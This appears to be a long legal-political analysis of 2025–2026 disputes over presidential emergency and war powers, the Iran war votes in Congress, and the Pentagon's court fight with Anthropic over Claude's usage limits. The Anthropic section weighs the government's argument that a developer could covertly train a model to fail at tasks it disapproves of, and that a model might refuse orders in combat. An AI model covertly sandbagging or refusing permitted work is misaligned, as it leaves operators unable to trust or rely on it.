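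On October 23, 2026, the same three Ninth Circuit judges who had deferred to Trump in the Los Angeles case 16 months earlier ruled against him 2 to 1, with one of his own appointees in the majority. The majority held that a rebellion has to be violent, armed, organized and aimed at the government as a whole, and that Trump's claim of one in Los Angeles fell outside any "range of honest judgment". The dissenter, also a Trump appointee, thought the court should not have ruled because the administration had asked to drop its appeal (Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*). If the court had allowed that, the government would have avoided a precedent here too.

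Troops remain in Washington, DC, under a different law, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump’s California National Guard deployment unlawful*. The capital has no governor, and the president commands its Guard directly. In 2025, a federal judge found that the deployment was probably unlawful, but an appeals court let it continue.

The men on the March 2025 deportation flights were in a foreign prison within hours, and no American court could order El Salvador to release them, whereas the government could send the troops in Chicago home. This difference probably explains more about how well the court orders worked than any difference in the judges' willingness to defer to the executive.

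### What a 30-day limit would have done

The 30-day limit in the ARTICLE ONE Act is still the main proposal for changing the National Emergencies Act. An emergency that Congress approved would need another vote each year. In the Senate's 2019 version, a president whose emergency had lapsed could not declare a new one over the same circumstances during that term. The Brennan Center and, on the political right, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation both want such a limit. The foundation warned in May 2026 that the next president would inherit these powers and almost certainly expand them.

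The votes that Congress did take give a rough idea of which emergencies would have survived:

| Emergency | 30-day deadline | Nearest vote | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, January 20, 2025 | February 19 | Senate refused to end it, 52 to 47, on February 26 | Approved |
| Drugs from Canada, February 1, 2025 | March 3 | Senate voted to end it, 51 to 48, on April 2 | Lapsed |
| Trade deficit, April 2, 2025 | May 2 | Senate tied 49 to 49 on April 30 | Probably lapsed |

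Two senators missed the April 30 vote, which ended in a tie, and both had voted against the Canadian tariffs four weeks earlier. Had they been present, the Senate would probably have voted 51 to 49 against the worldwide tariffs, a month after Trump announced them and more than nine months before the Supreme Court ruled. Congress would almost certainly have approved the border emergency, since Republicans held both chambers and had campaigned on the issue.

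The bill might not have applied to the tariffs, because it exempted emergencies that rest on IEEPA alone. On its face, that exemption covers the trade-deficit emergency. Whether it covers the Canadian tariffs is less clear, because the order imposing them extended a border emergency that also used military powers. If the exemption covered both, the bill would probably have ended none of the emergencies in the table. Sponsors could fix this and still protect sanctions programs by limiting the exemption to orders that block property or transactions.

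The bill would not have affected the deportations or the troop deployments either, because neither the Alien Enemies Act nor section 12406 requires a declared emergency. Diamond points out that Trump would almost certainly veto it, and therefore proposes that judges examine the facts more closely when an administration has a record of misleading them, by holding hearings and making officials hand over documents. Oldham's objection is stronger against this proposal than against the Fifth Circuit's ruling, which mostly interpreted a statute. Judges are badly placed to second-guess intelligence about a foreign threat, but much better placed to find out whether a city is on fire. In Portland, the false figures came to light only because the government had to defend them in court.

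## The Iran war and Congress's vote to end it, 2025 to 2026

On September 2, 2025, US forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean whose crew the administration accused of smuggling drugs. More strikes followed there and in the eastern Pacific. Trump's report to Congress on the first strike started the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit on unauthorized fighting. The limit ran out in early November, but the strikes continued. A senior official told the Washington Post that they were not "hostilities", because drones carried out most of them and the boats' crews were too far away to endanger any American. Obama's lawyers had argued much the same about Libya. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* points out that the same kind of strike must have counted as hostilities in September, since nothing else about it would have required a report.

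The Senate voted 51 to 48 in October 2025 to reject a resolution against the boat strikes, and 51 to 49 in November to reject one against attacking Venezuela. The House rejected similar measures in December, by 216 to 210 and 213 to 211.

On January 3, 2026, US forces raided Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The administration called this a law enforcement operation with military support. The Office of Legal Counsel, applying the test it had used for Libya, had advised beforehand that the raid would not amount to a war in the constitutional sense. Five days after the raid, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to take up a resolution against further force in Venezuela. Trump attacked the five Republicans who had supported it, and two of them changed sides. On January 14 the Senate set the resolution aside by 51 to 50, with Vice President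 Vance breaking the tie. Republican leaders argued that there was nothing to end, because no US forces were fighting in Venezuela. A House resolution failed later that month in a 215 to 215 tie.

### Sixty days of war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. Trump had not asked Congress for authorization. Days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel had been about to strike and that Iran "would immediately come after us", according to Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault*. This is a weak claim of self-defense, because the attack Rubio anticipated would have been retaliation for Israel's strike.

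Trump sent Congress a report on March 2, within the War Powers Resolution's 48-hour deadline. This made May 1 the last day for fighting without congressional authorization. Like most presidents, he described the report only as "consistent with" the law.

On April 7 he ordered a two-week ceasefire, which he later extended. On April 13 the navy began blockading Iranian ports. Six days later a US destroyer fired on an Iranian ship to disable it, and Marines boarded and seized it.

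Trump could have claimed up to 30 more days to withdraw the troops safely, but he did not. He wrote to Congress on May 1 that there had been no exchange of fire since April 7, and that "the hostilities that began on February 28, 2026, have terminated". If the hostilities ended when the firing stopped, they ended more than three weeks before the deadline.

Earlier presidents had set precedents for this argument. Reagan treated clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, each with its own report to Congress and its own 60-day clock. Obama did the same in the first months of the campaign against the Islamic State, as did Biden with air strikes on Iranian-backed militias. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, calls this "salami slicing".

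Trump's version was harder to defend. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) notes that the War Powers Resolution also covers situations where fighting is clearly imminent, which the executive branch has long taken to mean a serious risk to US forces from hostile fire. Trump was threatening to resume the attack at any moment, and US forces were enforcing a blockade, which the Supreme Court treated as an act of war in the *Prize Cases* of 1863. The claim about exchanges of fire also left out the seizure of April 19. It became even harder to maintain three days after the letter, when US forces escorting ships through the Strait of Hormuz shot down Iranian drones and missiles and destroyed six speedboats.

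The administration could reply that the blockade and the escorts were new operations. Earlier presidents who made that argument filed a new report each time, but Anderson found no public sign that Trump had done so. A 2023 law requires a report after any unauthorized attack or hostilities, even defensive ones.

In the letter, Trump also admitted that hostilities had begun on February 28, a concession presidents usually avoid. Tess Bridgeman, a former National Security Council lawyer, told a Brookings session for congressional staff that a court could therefore rely on that date without having to define "hostilities" itself.

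Trump had said earlier on May 1 that requiring him to get authorization would be "totally unconstitutional". Yet he left that claim out of the letter and tried to show he had obeyed the law. Anderson thinks presidents do this to lower the risk of a lawsuit or a revolt in Congress, and that the deadline therefore restrains them a little. The deadline changed at least one vote. Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, supported a withdrawal resolution for the first time on April 30, citing the approaching breach of the 60-day limit.

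### How H.Con.Res. 86 passed

By early May, the Senate had voted down six joint resolutions to end the war, and the House had voted down two concurrent resolutions. House members used concurrent resolutions because the War Powers Resolution lets them force a vote on those over their leaders' objections, but not on joint resolutions. Senators can force a vote on a joint resolution, and they prefer that form because it can become law.

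The opponents first succeeded on May 19, when the Senate voted 50 to 47 to take a joint resolution out of committee. House leaders, apparently expecting to lose, then postponed a vote on H.Con.Res. 86, a concurrent resolution from Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat. The House passed it on June 3 by 215 to 208.

The Senate passed it on June 23 by 50 to 48. States Newsroom's *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump* (2026) lists four Republicans in favor: Collins, Lisa Murkowski, Rand Paul and Bill Cassidy, who had just lost his primary to a candidate Trump endorsed. One Democrat, John Fetterman, voted no. Two Republicans, Mitch McConnell and Dave McCormick, did not vote. If both had voted no, the Senate would have tied 50 to 50, and Vance could have broken the tie in Trump's favor.

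This was the first time both chambers had used this part of the 1973 law to direct a president to end a war. The House had passed three such resolutions by itself, over Somalia in 1993, Iraq in 2014 and Iran in 2020, but none of them left the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In two of those cases the committee's leaders seem to have objected that the House had not used the statute's verb, "remove", which Meeks did use.

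It was easier for the Senate to order Trump to end the war because he said it was already over. Under an interim agreement with Iran, he had lifted the blockade and the sanctions on Iranian oil while the two governments negotiated. The resolution also exempted forces needed to defend the United States or an ally "from imminent attack", so a president who describes all his operations as defensive could claim to be complying with it.

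### Whether it binds the president

Trump did not comply with H.Con.Res. 86. Rubio and other officials say such resolutions are unconstitutional under *Chadha*, the 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes. In their view, the resolution imposed no duty on Trump because it never went to him to sign or veto.

Meeks calls the concurrent resolution binding. The War Powers Resolution says that forces "shall be removed by the President if the Congress so directs by concurrent resolution", and no court has ruled on that clause. His best argument is that *Chadha* concerned a power Congress had given to the executive, whereas the Constitution gives the power to declare war to Congress itself. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* cites the law professor Michael Glennon for the view that the Court could distinguish the two situations, but doubts that the Court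 will do so soon. Every declaration of war that Congress has passed went to the president for his signature, which also weakens Meeks's case because it suggests that the war power does not exempt Congress from the usual procedure.

Anderson (2026) argues in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that the resolution may matter in court even if it has no force of law. The executive branch defends fighting without authorization mainly by arguing that Congress has long accepted the practice, and a vote by both chambers against this war is plain evidence that Congress did not accept it. Government lawyers have themselves cited nonbinding resolutions that supported a president. The vote also weakens Trump's position under Jackson's ranking, because he is now defying Congress's stated will. Several judges who dismissed earlier suits said they might rule if Congress and the president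 reached an open impasse.

These are good arguments, but later votes have weakened them. The Senate has rejected three similar measures since June, and government lawyers can cite those votes as evidence that Congress changed its mind.

| 2026 vote | Yes | No | Fighting at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, April 16 | 213 | 214 | Ceasefire, with a blockade |
| Senate, April 30 | 47 | 50 | Ceasefire, with a blockade |
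| Senate, May 19, to take a resolution out of committee | 50 | 47 | Ceasefire, with a blockade |
| House, June 3, H.Con.Res. 86 | 215 | 208 | Ceasefire |
| Senate, June 23, H.Con.Res. 86 | 50 | 48 | Interim agreement, no blockade |
| House, July 23 | 214 | 208 | Nightly air strikes |
| Senate, July 23 | 47 | 49 | Nightly air strikes |
| House, September 15, H.Con.Res. 93 | 220 | 204 | Continuing war |
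| Senate, September 24 | 49 | 50 | Continuing war |
| Senate, November 19, H.Con.Res. 93 | 48 | 51 | Exchanges of fire |

### The war resumes

The truce collapsed in early July. Trump declared the ceasefire over, restored the blockade and resumed bombing. The administration suggested that these were new hostilities with a new 60-day clock. If Congress accepted that, a president could fight indefinitely by pausing every two months. Representative John Larson, a Connecticut Democrat, disputed the "new conflict" theory and announced that he was preparing a lawsuit and a bill to cut off funds (Larson's office, *‘We Must Cut Off Funding’*, 2026). Even under that theory, a clock that started in July would have run out by the end of September unless the fighting had stopped again.

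On July 23 the House passed another withdrawal resolution with four Republican votes. Hours later the Senate blocked a separate one. *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that Collins was the only Republican senator to support it and that four others did not vote. In September seven House Republicans backed a third resolution (CBS News, *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*). The Senate rejected that one on November 19, its first vote on the war since the midterm elections. Cassidy, who had supported H.Con.Res. 86 in June, voted no. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who had voted yes in September, also voted no, according to Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*.

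### Who could sue

NIAC Action, an advocacy group for Iranian Americans, sued Trump in federal court in Washington on September 24. The group asked for a declaration that the war is unconstitutional and did not initially seek an order to stop it, according to Scripps News. This limited request makes it easier for a judge to rule for the group, because the judge would not have to direct the military during a war.

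The organization claims standing based on harm to its members' families in Iran. Truthout's *Iranian American Organization Sues Trump to Demand End to War on Iran* describes a grandmother in Tehran who could not leave during the bombing because she relies on an oxygen machine, and a member's second cousin who was killed by a missile. In November eight Iranian civilians joined the suit, including the father of a girl who died when a strike hit her school in Minab on the first day of the war. On December 4 the plaintiffs asked the judge to rule without a trial, arguing that nobody disputes the relevant facts.

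The death of a child is clearly a concrete injury, and the members of Congress who sued over Kosovo and Libya had no comparable one. But the American members' own injuries are less direct than their relatives', and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside US territory generally have no rights under the Constitution. The plaintiffs can answer that they are enforcing a limit on the president's power, not claiming a personal right. Because they also rely on the constitutional clause that lets Congress declare war, the judge would have to decide whether the conflict is a war, which is harder than deciding whether 60 days have passed.

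Soldiers probably have a stronger claim to standing. During the Vietnam War, courts consistently allowed service members who faced deployment to challenge its legality. But today's volunteers may fear that suing would hurt their careers, and the military can end a soldier's case by reassigning him. Anderson suggests that states could sue too. Public universities in California and Virginia, for instance, may have to refund tuition to students whom the military calls up.

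The House could also sue as an institution. In July Meeks introduced a resolution that would require Speaker Mike Johnson to sue Trump, according to Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'*. The Supreme Court has suggested that a chamber may have standing where individual members do not, and the judge in the 1990 Gulf War case faulted the plaintiffs for lacking a majority. From January a Democratic House could authorize a suit without the Senate or the president. But Congress might lose, and a ruling that *Chadha* bars the concurrent resolution would set a precedent, on a question that is now open, that every later president could cite.

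### The votes Congress needs

Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and take control in January 2027. Vance wrote after the election, "The reason we lost is the war." Anderson (2026) points out in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that Democrats will still lack the votes to end a filibuster alone and will be far short of the number needed to override a veto.

| Option | House | Senate | What Trump can do |
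|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrent resolution to withdraw | Majority | Majority | Ignore it, as he did in June |
| Joint resolution to withdraw | Majority, then two-thirds after a veto | Majority, then two-thirds after a veto | Veto it |
| Funding ban in a spending bill he needs | Majority | 60 to end a filibuster | Veto it and risk a shutdown |
| Refusal of extra money for the war | A majority against, or | 41 against | Use money he already has |
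| Lawsuit by the House | Majority | None | Ask the court to dismiss it |

Refusing money is the easiest of these because Congress does not have to act. The administration asked for about $87 billion in extra defense spending. NIAC says the largest items include $21 billion for munitions and $17.3 billion for operating costs. But a refusal does not prohibit anything, and the Pentagon can keep fighting with funds and weapons it already has. Refusing the money also leaves US forces short of interceptors while Iran is firing at their bases, which makes many members reluctant to do it.

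A funding ban is stronger because it applies to every official who spends the money. The Antideficiency Act makes it illegal to spend more than Congress has provided for a purpose, with criminal penalties for officials who do so knowingly. Congress can also pass a ban without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto if it attaches the ban to a bill the president needs. It stopped the bombing of Cambodia this way in 1973. After Trump vetoed the Yemen resolution in 2019, its supporters got narrower limits into later annual defense laws, which he signed because he needed their other provisions.

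### The December 11 deadline

Government funding expires on December 11, 2026, and Banner and Backbone's *Nine Senate Democrats Move to Defund the Iran War by Dec. 11* (2026) notes that Republicans hold only 53 of the 60 Senate votes they need to extend it. On December 1, Senators Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley proposed terms. Their amendment would bar the Defense Department from spending money on any use of force against Iran until Congress authorizes the war. According to Senator Jeff Merkley's office's *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding* (2026), it makes exceptions for:

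- defense against an attack
- intelligence work
- support for allies that does not involve operations
- evacuating American citizens

In return, Democrats would approve some of the money Trump wants for munitions. Kaine admitted that using the power of the purse to stop a war is unusual but said, "This is the only choice we have," according to ABC News' *Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump’s war in Iran* (2026).

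The dispute is mostly about the blockade. The Duckworth amendment counts a blockade as a use of force, and Republican negotiators want that wording removed. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said on December 4 that the two parties were "90% there" and waiting for the White House. He also called the amendment "a fiction", because the administration already classifies all its actions against Iran as defensive (Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems* (2026)). Duckworth and Kaine reply that international law treats a blockade as an offensive operation, so the ban would cover the blockade even without that wording (Jewish Insider's *Democrats leading push to defund Iran war also want to end blockade* (2026)).

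They have the better legal argument, but Kennedy is probably right about what would happen. The officials who decide whether an operation is defensive work for the president, and a court could take months to correct them, if one agreed to hear the case. If the final text does not mention the blockade, the ban may do little more than make it harder for Trump to order another major bombing campaign, though that would still be useful because he considered one after the election. The amendment would also require the Pentagon to notify Congress within three days of any defensive operation, giving members a record to check his claims against.

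Democrats concede that the administration might try to get around even a clear ban, and Trump's transfer of military money to the border wall shows how it could. Funding munitions carries a separate risk, because it could be taken as authorizing the war. Clinton's lawyers argued in 1999 that Congress had authorized the Kosovo war by paying for it, and Executive Functions' *The Stakes in the Coming Fight Over Appropriations for the Iran War* finds their basic reasoning plausible. Any bill that pays for missiles should therefore state that it does not authorize the war.

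Senate Majority Leader John Thune hoped to finish a deal over the weekend of December 5. House Republicans were less willing. Tom Cole, chair of the House Appropriations Committee, said he would not support any measure the president opposes, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026). Democrats were not united either. Rainey's *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (2026) reports that Rosa DeLauro, who is expected to succeed Cole, doubted the value of a shutdown because it "does not end the war". Hakeem Jeffries, likely the next speaker, preferred another withdrawal resolution to a funding ban, according to Common Dreams' *With Democratic Leaders 'Missing in Action,' Duckworth Says Cut Off Iran War*. That seems a poor choice because Trump ignored such a resolution in June.

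Democrats lose little by waiting if the stopgap runs only to March, though the war would go on in the meantime. Democrats would control both chambers when the stopgap expires, and Congress had not yet passed any of the 12 regular spending bills for the year, so Trump would still need their votes.

Some members also want to rewrite the War Powers Resolution. Two bills from 2021, the National Security Powers Act and the National Security Reforms and Accountability Act, would define "hostilities", shorten the 60-day limit to 20 days and automatically cut off money once that limit passed. The automatic cutoff matters most, because opponents of a war would no longer need to win a vote to end it. Trump would almost certainly veto either bill, so supporters may have to wait for a president willing to sign one.

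### Does Congress act only when a war goes badly?

A common complaint is that Congress restrains presidents only when their wars go badly, and much of what happened in 2026 fits that pattern. The boat strikes and the raid on Caracas did little harm to the United States, and the resolutions over them failed. The resolutions on Iran also failed at first, and began to pass only after fuel prices had risen and the public had turned against the war. By December the war had killed at least 23 US troops.

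But a war that was going badly was not enough to produce a Senate majority for ending it. Support in the Senate peaked in June, during the truce, and fell when the bombing resumed. In November, two weeks after an election that the vice president said his party had lost because of the war, only three Republican senators voted to end it. Of the five House Republicans who broke with Trump to support the September resolution and then faced voters in November, four lost, according to *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump’s authority to launch further Iran strikes* (Weiss, 2026). Party loyalty explains these votes better than the state of the war does, and the midterms gave Congress more leverage mainly by changing which party controls it.

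Some members did act for other reasons. Collins cited the legal deadline, and Paul has opposed unauthorized wars for years. The Senate agreed to debate Venezuela just five days after a successful raid, although it backed down within a week.

Another problem with the complaint is that few successful operations last long enough for a vote. Just Security describes a New York University review of nearly 40 reports in which presidents said they had used force to answer a threat or to protect or rescue Americans. In 30 of those cases, the operation ended within two days, before the report was due. Congress mostly votes on wars that drag on, which have usually gone worse than the president expected. The 60-day limit therefore does not restrain a president who can win within a week.

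## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

On February 27, 2026, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using products from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The military used Claude in the strikes anyway, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon would not accept such limits from a contractor. The lawsuits that followed were the first large test of whether the government can force an AI developer to drop limits on military use, and two federal courts reached opposite results.

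### The two exclusions

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Throughout this time, the terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms, because it could not see what military users asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut off a model that the Pentagon had installed.

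In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company excluded autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough for a use where mistakes could kill people. He defended the surveillance exclusion by arguing that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough.

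A manufacturer is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable. The surveillance argument is more open to objection because it concerns what the law ought to forbid, which Congress normally decides. But a company can decline to sell its product for a use it dislikes, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which excludes a supplier from government work on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. On February 26, Amodei said publicly that the company could not "in good conscience"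 agree.

Trump posted his order on social media at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left" company. He gave agencies that relied on Claude six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

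This second order reached far beyond government work. Amazon and Google, both Pentagon contractors, supply the computing that Anthropic runs on. If they had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic might have been unable to operate. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that even the milder restrictions on companies that use equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei took an act of Congress.

Within a day, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own contract for classified Pentagon work. It said the contract ruled out the same two uses, as well as high-stakes automated decisions. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published wording may amount to little more than "all lawful use". If the contract did impose the limits OpenAI described, the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for terms it had accepted from OpenAI.

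### The government's case

One of the two main arguments from the government's lawyers was that a private contractor may not set military policy. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a memo of March 2 that Anthropic's terms would give it an "operational veto". By his account, the company had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. That would be a bad arrangement in the middle of a battle. Even Endrias and Rozenshtein, who think the designation was illegal, accept that a vendor that can restrict uses during an operation is a real reliability problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the military cannot plan properly if a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

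The other argument was that nobody can inspect an AI model well enough to rule out sabotage. At a hearing on July 30, Justice Department lawyers called these models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The concern was that Anthropic might train its next model to fail at tasks it disapproved of, and the Pentagon's testers might not notice.

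That is possible, since testers can try only a small share of the situations in which a model will be used. But the same is true of every AI developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than the others. Anthropic differed from other developers in that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company. Michael had also claimed at first that Anthropic could shut off or alter Claude during an operation. The government stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no such access.

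### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth signed two designations on March 3 under two procurement laws with similar wording. When Endrias and Rozenshtein wrote, the only publicly known use of either law was a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
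| Nature of the risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the company | None required | 30 days to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |

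Both laws require the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth also declared an urgent national security need, which let him skip the 30 days' notice under section 4713.

Anthropic filed both suits on March 9. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. She left the Pentagon free to replace Claude by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

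On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the section 4713 designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the three judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and expedited the case. But the Pentagon could keep excluding the company in the meantime, so Anthropic's victory in California had not restored its military business.

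### The August judgment

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, on three main grounds.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology in their posts, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern.

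She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice and no chance to respond beforehand. At a hearing, the company could easily have corrected the memo's main claim about its access to Claude.

Finally, the designation violated section 3252 itself. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its position openly. Hegseth had also not told Congress what less intrusive measures he had considered. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin saw this as further evidence that sabotage was not the real concern.

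The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. But its lawyer would not say at the hearing whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

Anthropic lost one claim that matters for presidential power generally. It argued, citing the steel seizure case, that neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed Trump to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that alleging a president exceeded a statute is not by itself a constitutional claim, and that Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked constitutional authority of his own. Her ruling against the government-wide ban therefore rests on the ban's motive and the lack of a hearing. A similar ban would be harder to challenge if the president gave the company notice first and did not insult it.

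A separate order canceled the section 3252 designation, made the March injunction permanent and refused even a short delay, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government's earlier appeal against the March injunction was already on hold because both sides had agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

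On September 3, Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). This was accurate because Lin had canceled only one of the two designations, and the other was still in force.

### The D.C. Circuit disagrees

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by 2 to 1. The main question was whether "otherwise manipulate" in section 4713 requires a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that it does not. In his view, it is enough that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court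 Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions under section 3252, because that section uses words such as "adversary" and "subvert", which suggest hostility.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and thought it should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. This seems the better reading, because Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage or malice if it meant to cover every restriction a supplier builds into its product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the majority's reading would let the government designate a software company just because it can push updates or cut off customers who do not pay. Still, Katsas has a practical point, since a model that refuses an order in combat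 is equally dangerous to the soldiers relying on it whatever the supplier's motives.

The majority rejected the constitutional claims as well. It held that a chance to object afterwards was enough when the Pentagon needed to act quickly, and that the Pentagon had removed Anthropic because of the contract dispute, not its public statements. It also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slower review of each use of Claude.

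Both courts relied on the Pentagon's continued negotiations with Anthropic. Katsas concluded from them that the Pentagon had not been trying to punish the company for its views, while Lin concluded that officials did not really think Anthropic was a saboteur. Both could be right if the Pentagon cared mainly about the contract and never considered Anthropic a saboteur. The two rulings also covered different measures. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own supply chain, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude or why a defense contractor could not buy it for unrelated work.

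On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had extended a law about hostile foreign actors so that it could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar civilian agencies from using Claude.

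### Could a priority order compel a model without limits?

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on it. He probably had in mind a priority order under Title I. The government might have ordered Anthropic either to supply the existing model without the two contractual exclusions or to train a new version without built-in safeguards. Joel Dodge, an industrial policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, told AP that either would be unprecedented.

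The government's best argument is that section 101 lets the president judge which orders national defense requires, and courts would be reluctant to second-guess him in wartime. The first demand also would not require a new product, because the Pentagon already had the model and the exclusions were only contract terms. Similarly, a steel mill could hardly refuse a priority order because it disapproved of how the army used its tanks.

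Anthropic could answer that Congress gave the president this power to put government orders ahead of others, whereas the Pentagon faced no delay and was disputing the terms of use. Anthropic could also invoke the Commerce Department rule on buyers who reject a supplier's usual terms, since its military terms had always included the two exclusions.

That protection is weaker than it looks, because it comes from a regulation the administration could rewrite. If the administration did so beforehand, a court might well side with the government on the first demand. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, told AP that the government might try to overrule a company's refusal, and that litigation seemed realistic if neither side backed down.

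An order to train a model without safeguards would be much harder to defend, because Anthropic would have to create a product it had chosen not to make and considered unsafe. Title I also does not cover employment contracts, so the government could not use it to keep the company's engineers from quitting. A president who wanted this power would take much less legal risk by asking Congress for it.

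The threat to use the Defense Production Act later weakened the government's case in court. Lin pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with designating it a danger a few days later.

### Nvidia's board

The act came up again in November 2026, after Jensen Huang lost his job as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, considered using it to pressure the company's board into rehiring him, according to a Washington Post report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The act gives a president no authority over who runs a private company, but an administration official told The Washington Post that the government could use it to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military projects.

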